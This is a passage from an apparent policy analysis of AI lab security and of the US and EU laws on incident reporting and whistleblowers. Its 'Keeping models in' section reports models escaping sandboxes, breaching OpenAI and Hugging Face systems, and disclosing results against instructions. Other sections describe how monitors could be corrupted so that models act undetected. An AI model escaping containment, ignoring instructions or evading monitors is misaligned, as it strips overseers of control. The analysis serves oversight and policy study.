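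Researchers trying to make models more capable would have the same problems, but safety research may suffer more because it doesn't yet have much theory that people could develop without access to the newest models. As AI systems get better at research, a lab that doesn't trust them enough to let them work freely inside a secure network will lose more and more help.

OpenAI said that meeting its tighter standards in 2026 had required substantial engineering and "caused significant costs and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

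But OpenAI also chose to move safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. A lab can therefore decide to some extent whose work is delayed most. If it restores safety research first and leaves other work paused, safety researchers may even gain time relative to the rest of the company. That choice might be harder to defend to investors the longer the delay lasts.

### Is sabotage as dangerous as theft?

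RAND's 2024 study was about theft, but safety researchers increasingly worry about sabotage. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage, and a saboteur doesn't have to damage the main model.

Labs plan to control models they don't fully trust by having other models watch them. An attacker could corrupt the monitor, perhaps through its training data, so that it ignores certain behaviour. If the main model is inclined to act against its developers, it can then do so undetected. An aligned model may also be vulnerable to tampering. A lab that trusts its model is likely to watch it less closely, so an attacker who changes the model's behaviour has more freedom to exploit it.

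Thiergart thought the incentive for sabotage would grow as labs came to rely on AI to do their research. If progress became very fast, a lab that lost weeks to sabotage might never catch up. Even subtle damage that made a model perform slightly worse could waste a lot of time and computing power. This argument depends on AI research accelerating that much, which nobody has yet seen. If progress stays gradual, a lab that finds sabotage could restore an earlier copy of the model and lose only some time.

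The labs' frameworks have begun to address sabotage. DeepMind's covers "unauthorized modification" as well as theft, and Anthropic's includes weights that an attacker has altered as well as stolen ones. Both go beyond RAND's 2024 study. A lab would notice an armed robbery of a data centre sooner than a slight change in what a model learns, so measures against sabotage may be harder to test than measures against theft.

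### Is partial security worth having?

Some people with security experience doubt that SL5 would protect weights for two years against a state's most determined effort while the lab is also using them. They also doubt that labs would ever accept the isolation and limits on suppliers that SL5 requires.

Even if they are right, money spent on security isn't wasted, because each improvement stops some thieves. A state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, whereas a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. Stopping gangs but not states could therefore prevent much of the misuse, even if it did little to preserve a country's lead. It would help less if someone later stole the model from the state.

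Partial security could also give people time to find better solutions. Thiergart thinks strong containment could do this, but doesn't believe anyone could contain a superintelligence indefinitely. Anthropic makes a different argument for gradual improvement. It hopes that setting achievable public goals will get different parts of the company to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

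A lab that puts off basic measures because SL5 is impossible gets none of these benefits. The trade-off becomes harder at the upper levels, where each added measure stops fewer attackers and interferes more with research. RAND's experts reasonably disagreed about these levels, and nobody has yet published results from a lab operating fully at SL4 that could settle the disagreement.

### Do open-weight models make theft irrelevant?

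*Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most known frontier models from China have open weights, which reduces what a thief could gain by breaking into a lab. DeepMind allows for this by saying it may lower its recommended security for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection.

This is a good reason not to spend heavily on protecting an old model, but a weaker reason to relax about new ones. Labs use models internally before releasing them, and these can be much more capable than anything the public can download. A thief would therefore compare the free model with the lab's best unreleased one, not with its current product. Labs also can't be sure that foreign rivals will keep giving their weights away.

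Thiergart again answered mainly by pointing to sabotage. If Chinese labs caught up with American ones, they would have less reason to steal American models but perhaps more reason to disrupt the American labs' work. Other countries with strong hacking abilities might also have reasons to attack. Open models therefore weaken the case for guarding against theft more than the case for security as a whole.

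### Keeping models in

The events that did most to change OpenAI's research security in 2026 were breaches by its own models. In July, during tests of how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, several of them, running under reduced safeguards, got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model.

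Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also reached other companies' systems and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The behaviour that led to the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

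OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to events from 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have therefore checked the week of the attack more thoroughly than the earlier weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

The day before it announced the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had posted its test results on GitHub despite an instruction to keep them private. After OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

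RAND graded attackers by their money, time and skills, and assumed that they were people. An AI model would be an unusual attacker because it is already inside the lab, many copies of it can work at once, and background checks are no use against it. DeepMind says that its security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. It admits that RAND's levels weren't specifically designed for this, but uses them because it knows of no more useful reference.

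Some defences work against both people and models. If a lab cuts a cluster off from the internet, a thief has more trouble getting the weights out, and so does a model that tries to copy itself. Strict limits on access also reduce what either can do with a stolen password. A lab can also examine the calculations inside a model while the model is running, which it can't do with its staff. OpenAI's new system looks for suspicious activity at every token the model produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators.

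OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and tightened its monitoring. It later replayed the July incident through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, and new attacks are harder to catch.

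On 20 September, isolation failed again when an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The improved monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

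By November OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so that it can find weaknesses first. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

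OpenAI explicitly connects these changes to the July incident and Astra's abilities. It doesn't connect them to the 2023 intrusion or Aschenbrenner's memo, although some of the measures, such as tighter access and better monitoring, would also hinder spies.

The abilities that make models harder to contain also make their theft more dangerous. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called it a milestone that somebody had used an OpenAI model to find one previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown kernel flaws.

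RAND had used the example of an attacker with 50 zero-days to explain why a lab facing the most capable states would need many independent layers of defence. The number of flaws can mislead, because many are useful only to someone who already has some access, and OpenAI has been reporting critical ones so that they can be fixed. Still, if a stolen model can find many such flaws, a small group that obtains the model might be able to mount attacks that RAND expected only from states.

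## Security and disclosure duties in law and government policy, 2024 to 2026

The labs wrote their own safety frameworks and could rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large lab for breaking its own framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But these laws let each lab decide how strong its security should be, and they require surprisingly few incident reports. California came close to enacting a stricter law in 2024.

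### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). That was nearly four months before Aschenbrenner's interview. In August, both houses passed a version that mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

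Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" appropriate to the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-resourced attacker who tries to gain lasting access to a network, often for a government. Labs would therefore have had to consider attackers like those in RAND's upper grades, although the bill didn't name a security level. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

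The duty applied to models but not to the methods for building them. A developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. These included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning a disaster such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

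If a violation led to theft or certain other harms, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. He objected to the bill's overall approach rather than to protecting model weights. He said that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

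### Biden's memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which gave orders only to federal agencies, not private labs. It dealt with "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. Weights are the main example, but the definition sometimes includes training data and code, so it covers at least some algorithmic secrets.

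The memorandum made foreign operations against American AI companies a high priority for intelligence agencies and directed the government to give developers timely warnings. RAND had recommended this kind of cooperation. Labs didn't have to report anything in return. Biden issued the memorandum to carry out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked three months later. Trump also ordered a review of everything done under that order, so the memorandum's current status is uncertain.

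### The European code and the first requests for information

The European Union's AI Act is binding on companies that sell models in the EU. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The code's chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined but must still comply with the Act.

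Under the code, each company should set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. This is RAND's basic idea, except that the company chooses the goal. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the measures depend on the goal but include protecting unreleased model parameters, keeping intruders out of the network and guarding against insiders.

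Algorithmic secrets get less attention. The Act's preamble lists algorithms among the things a company could secure, but a preamble helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a duty. The code sets a five-day deadline for a first report to the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Two days before enforcement began, Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The officials were responding to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

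In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, without naming the companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they monitor the models after release, and whether outsiders evaluate them. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

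A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can therefore question a lab about its security even if the lab had no incident to report, but the answers go to officials rather than the public.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic and that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents.

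### The Action Plan and three state laws

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two weeks after the European code. It recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials work with American developers to protect AI innovations from hackers and insiders. "Innovations" is broad enough to include algorithmic secrets. The plan also proposes security standards for data centres and a centre where companies and the government can share information about threats to AI. These are instructions and suggestions for agencies, so the plan does not require any lab to meet a standard or report an intrusion.

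Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California as filling a gap left by the federal government. Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

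The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe the company's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't require the practices to be reasonable or strong enough to stop a particular attacker. As under Biden's executive order, a company could comply by honestly describing weak security and following the description. But under SB 53, the public can read the description, except for passages the company redacts to protect its trade secrets or security, and the state can punish the company for not following it.

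New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) was originally stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of the wording of California's law, including the clause on weights. It is slightly stricter in requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also follows California's law but adds a yearly audit.

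None of the three laws requires a framework to cover algorithmic secrets. They differ more in who receives reports and how fast:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
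| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe so |
| State's summary of incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, the first by January 2029 |
| Required audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

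If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the company notify any suitable authority, such as the police. Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, a year before its framework duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in practice set a national standard, since the labs operate in all of them. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

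### Would OpenAI have to report the 2023 intrusion today?

The intruder read employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology but reportedly took no weights or customer data, and nobody was physically hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly not have to report such an intrusion under any of the three state laws.

The laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident". The closest to this case is someone reading, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without permission, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The intruder reached no weights and injured nobody, so the case meets neither condition. Stealing messages doesn't fit the other three kinds either, which are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

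A lab might not have to report the theft of an entire model. If someone stole the weights in January and a terrorist used them to hurt people in June, then on the most natural reading of the definition of a critical safety incident, the theft would become reportable only in June. Even then, the lab could report it only after learning that its model was involved. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply before June, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

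The RAISE Act originally covered more incidents. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes a definition that included theft of weights without any injury, if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the critical failure of "any technical or administrative controls". SB 1047 had a similar clause. Under either, an official could have argued that an intruder in OpenAI's internal forum meant controls had failed. The state would also have had to show that stolen design notes made a disaster more likely, which would have been hard with the weaker models of 2023. SB 1047 also wouldn't have covered OpenAI's models of the time, because they were thought to fall below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

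European law is less clear. The code's five-day deadline applies to breaches that involve a model, and a stolen conversation about how to build a model may not count. A regulator could more easily argue that it does if the conversation contained a complete training recipe. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but it was written for damage caused by AI systems, not the theft of a developer's secrets. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, though a court might disagree.

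A company could still be penalized for what such an intrusion revealed, even if it did not have to report the intrusion. If its published framework promised to restrict access to algorithmic secrets and the intrusion showed that hundreds of employees could read them, California could fine it for failing to follow the framework. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. But someone would first have to tell the state about the intrusion, and the company could choose not to.

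New York is the most likely to close the gap. Its new office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It is uncertain whether the office could extend them to stolen messages, which the legislature left out of its definition.

Even if OpenAI had to report an incident, the public probably wouldn't learn about it from the report. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They will publish yearly summaries of "anonymized and aggregated information", leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, and California and Illinois may send them to their legislatures. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect confidential business information.

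SB 1047 might have been slightly better on this point. It explicitly exempted safety protocols and audit reports from the public records law but not incident reports, although officials could perhaps have found another reason to keep those reports secret. As things stand, the public would most likely learn about an intrusion like the one in 2023 the same way, through anonymous sources talking to a newspaper.

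### Would the law protect an employee who wrote to the board?

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI held it against him that he sent a security memo to board members and shared a document with outside researchers. California's new protections didn't exist when OpenAI dismissed him. Under them, an employee who did the same today would have a fair chance of protection for sending the memo but very little chance for sharing the document.

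SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A security engineer who guards model weights should qualify. Aschenbrenner's research at OpenAI was on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He could argue that this made him responsible for addressing such risk, since the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, but OpenAI could answer that he studied future systems and didn't manage present risks. A researcher who trains models and notices an unprotected server probably isn't covered. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected violations of the law.

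The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals one of two things. One is that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so a memo might qualify if it explained how a thief could get the weights and use them to kill many people. A general warning that China might steal training methods would be less likely to qualify.

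The other is a violation of the law. If a lab lacks protections it promised in its framework, an employee can report this without proving there is a risk of disaster. Basing a security memo on the broken promise is probably safer, and it gives employees a reason to read their company's framework closely.

The law also leaves unclear whether Aschenbrenner's memo went to a protected recipient. Protected recipients include the attorney general, federal authorities and "a person with authority over the covered employee". A board of directors has authority over the whole company, but its members normally exercise that authority together, and Aschenbrenner sent his memo to only a couple of them. A court might well decide that an individual director qualifies.

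An employee can avoid this uncertainty by using the anonymous internal channel that large developers must now provide. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share reports made through the channel with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. The quarterly schedule could be slow for an urgent weakness.

SB 53 would help an employee considerably in court, because she would have to show only that her report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in her dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI could no longer rely on its statement that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". It would have to prove that it would have dismissed him over the shared document alone. His claim that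 OpenAI called the memo "a major reason" for his dismissal would matter a great deal if he could substantiate it.

The shared document is a simpler case because SB 53 doesn't list outside researchers, journalists or independent safety organisations as recipients of protected disclosures. The law therefore doesn't protect an employee who sends a confidential document to three outside researchers for feedback, however important its contents. She might still win a case if the company customarily allowed such sharing, but her argument would be about her employment rather than whistleblowing.

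The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted employees to be able to take concerns to regulators, through anonymous channels, and also to a suitable independent organisation and sometimes the public. California's SB 53 adopted their ideas about regulators and anonymous channels but did not protect disclosure to outside organisations or the public. The law was in force when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, but it would not have protected them if they had passed secrets to METR or to Ryan Greenblatt, which they deny doing.

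The protections vary a good deal between the laws:

- SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. But its ban on retaliation named only disclosures to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner, so a memo sent straight to the board would have needed some other protection.
- Illinois protects nearly the same people and disclosures as California from January 2027, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients. It leaves out California's special rule on the burden of proof.
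- The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which may cover some memos but not a document sent to outside researchers.
- In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but it would be of little use to an employee in San Francisco.

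### Should the public hear about break-ins?

California's legislators found that whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" are key to transparency, and that prompt reports let the government respond to emerging dangers. But they also found that releasing incident reports to the public could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

Disclosure lets outsiders compare a lab's promises with its results. It could also help investors and customers reward labs with good security, which is hard when all labs publish similar assurances.

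Attackers can learn from a lab's detailed report what worked. They could exploit any unpatched flaw it describes, and a list of the systems an intruder failed to enter would show the next one which to avoid. This is mostly a reason to delay publication and leave out technical details. Six months after a breach, for example, a company could disclose that an intruder had used a stolen password to read research discussions, and that it had since changed its logins. That would help the public a lot without giving attackers much they could use.

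The effect on candour is harder to deal with. The reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a company that investigates thoroughly creates more work and embarrassment for itself than one that doesn't look. Employees may also write less frankly about a failure if they expect a prosecutor to read their account. Illinois makes this worse by sending reports directly to the attorney general, the same official who can sue the company. California sends them to an emergency agency first, though that agency may pass them on.

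The states chose confidential reporting, which answers much of this objection. But confidentiality doesn't explain why the duty to report is so narrow. A lab could confidentially tell officials about stolen weights, or about an intruder in its research forum, without informing attackers or the press. A better argument for a narrow duty is that labs face constant minor attacks and could overwhelm a small office with reports, but the states could have prevented that by excluding failed attacks and trivial losses. Confidential reporting also creates a security risk, because a government archive of every frontier lab's weaknesses would be worth stealing.

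Under Illinois law, an independent auditor will see a lab's unredacted documents from 2028, though the lab may make the auditor read them on site and forbid notes. The lab must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Outsiders will learn whether the auditor thought the lab had followed its framework, but a lab with poor security could still pass if its framework required too little.

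### What the legislators cited

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 1047 for a hearing. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opened with a long quotation from the "Right to Warn" letter, published two weeks earlier. This is the clearest link between that summer's events and a bill. The letter gave supporters a new argument, but the bill was already four months old. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, had justified the bill by citing recent advances in AI and the need to prevent critical harms.

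The findings in SB 53 cite an expert group on frontier AI that Newsom had convened and inconsistent voluntary reporting by labs. They don't mention the intrusion at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner or RAND. New York's findings are similar.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes an early memo by Alex Bores, who introduced the Act in the New York Assembly. The memo listed four things labs should do, including "Not fire employees that flag risks" and "Disclose major security incidents". OpenAI was accused in 2024 of failing to do both. The similarity suggests a connection, but the quoted list doesn't name OpenAI. The final Act has no section protecting employees who flag risks, and it requires labs to disclose a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt.

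The sponsors of Illinois's law gave more general reasons. Senator Mary Edly-Allen spoke of a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Representative Daniel Didech compared the law with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported from the signing.
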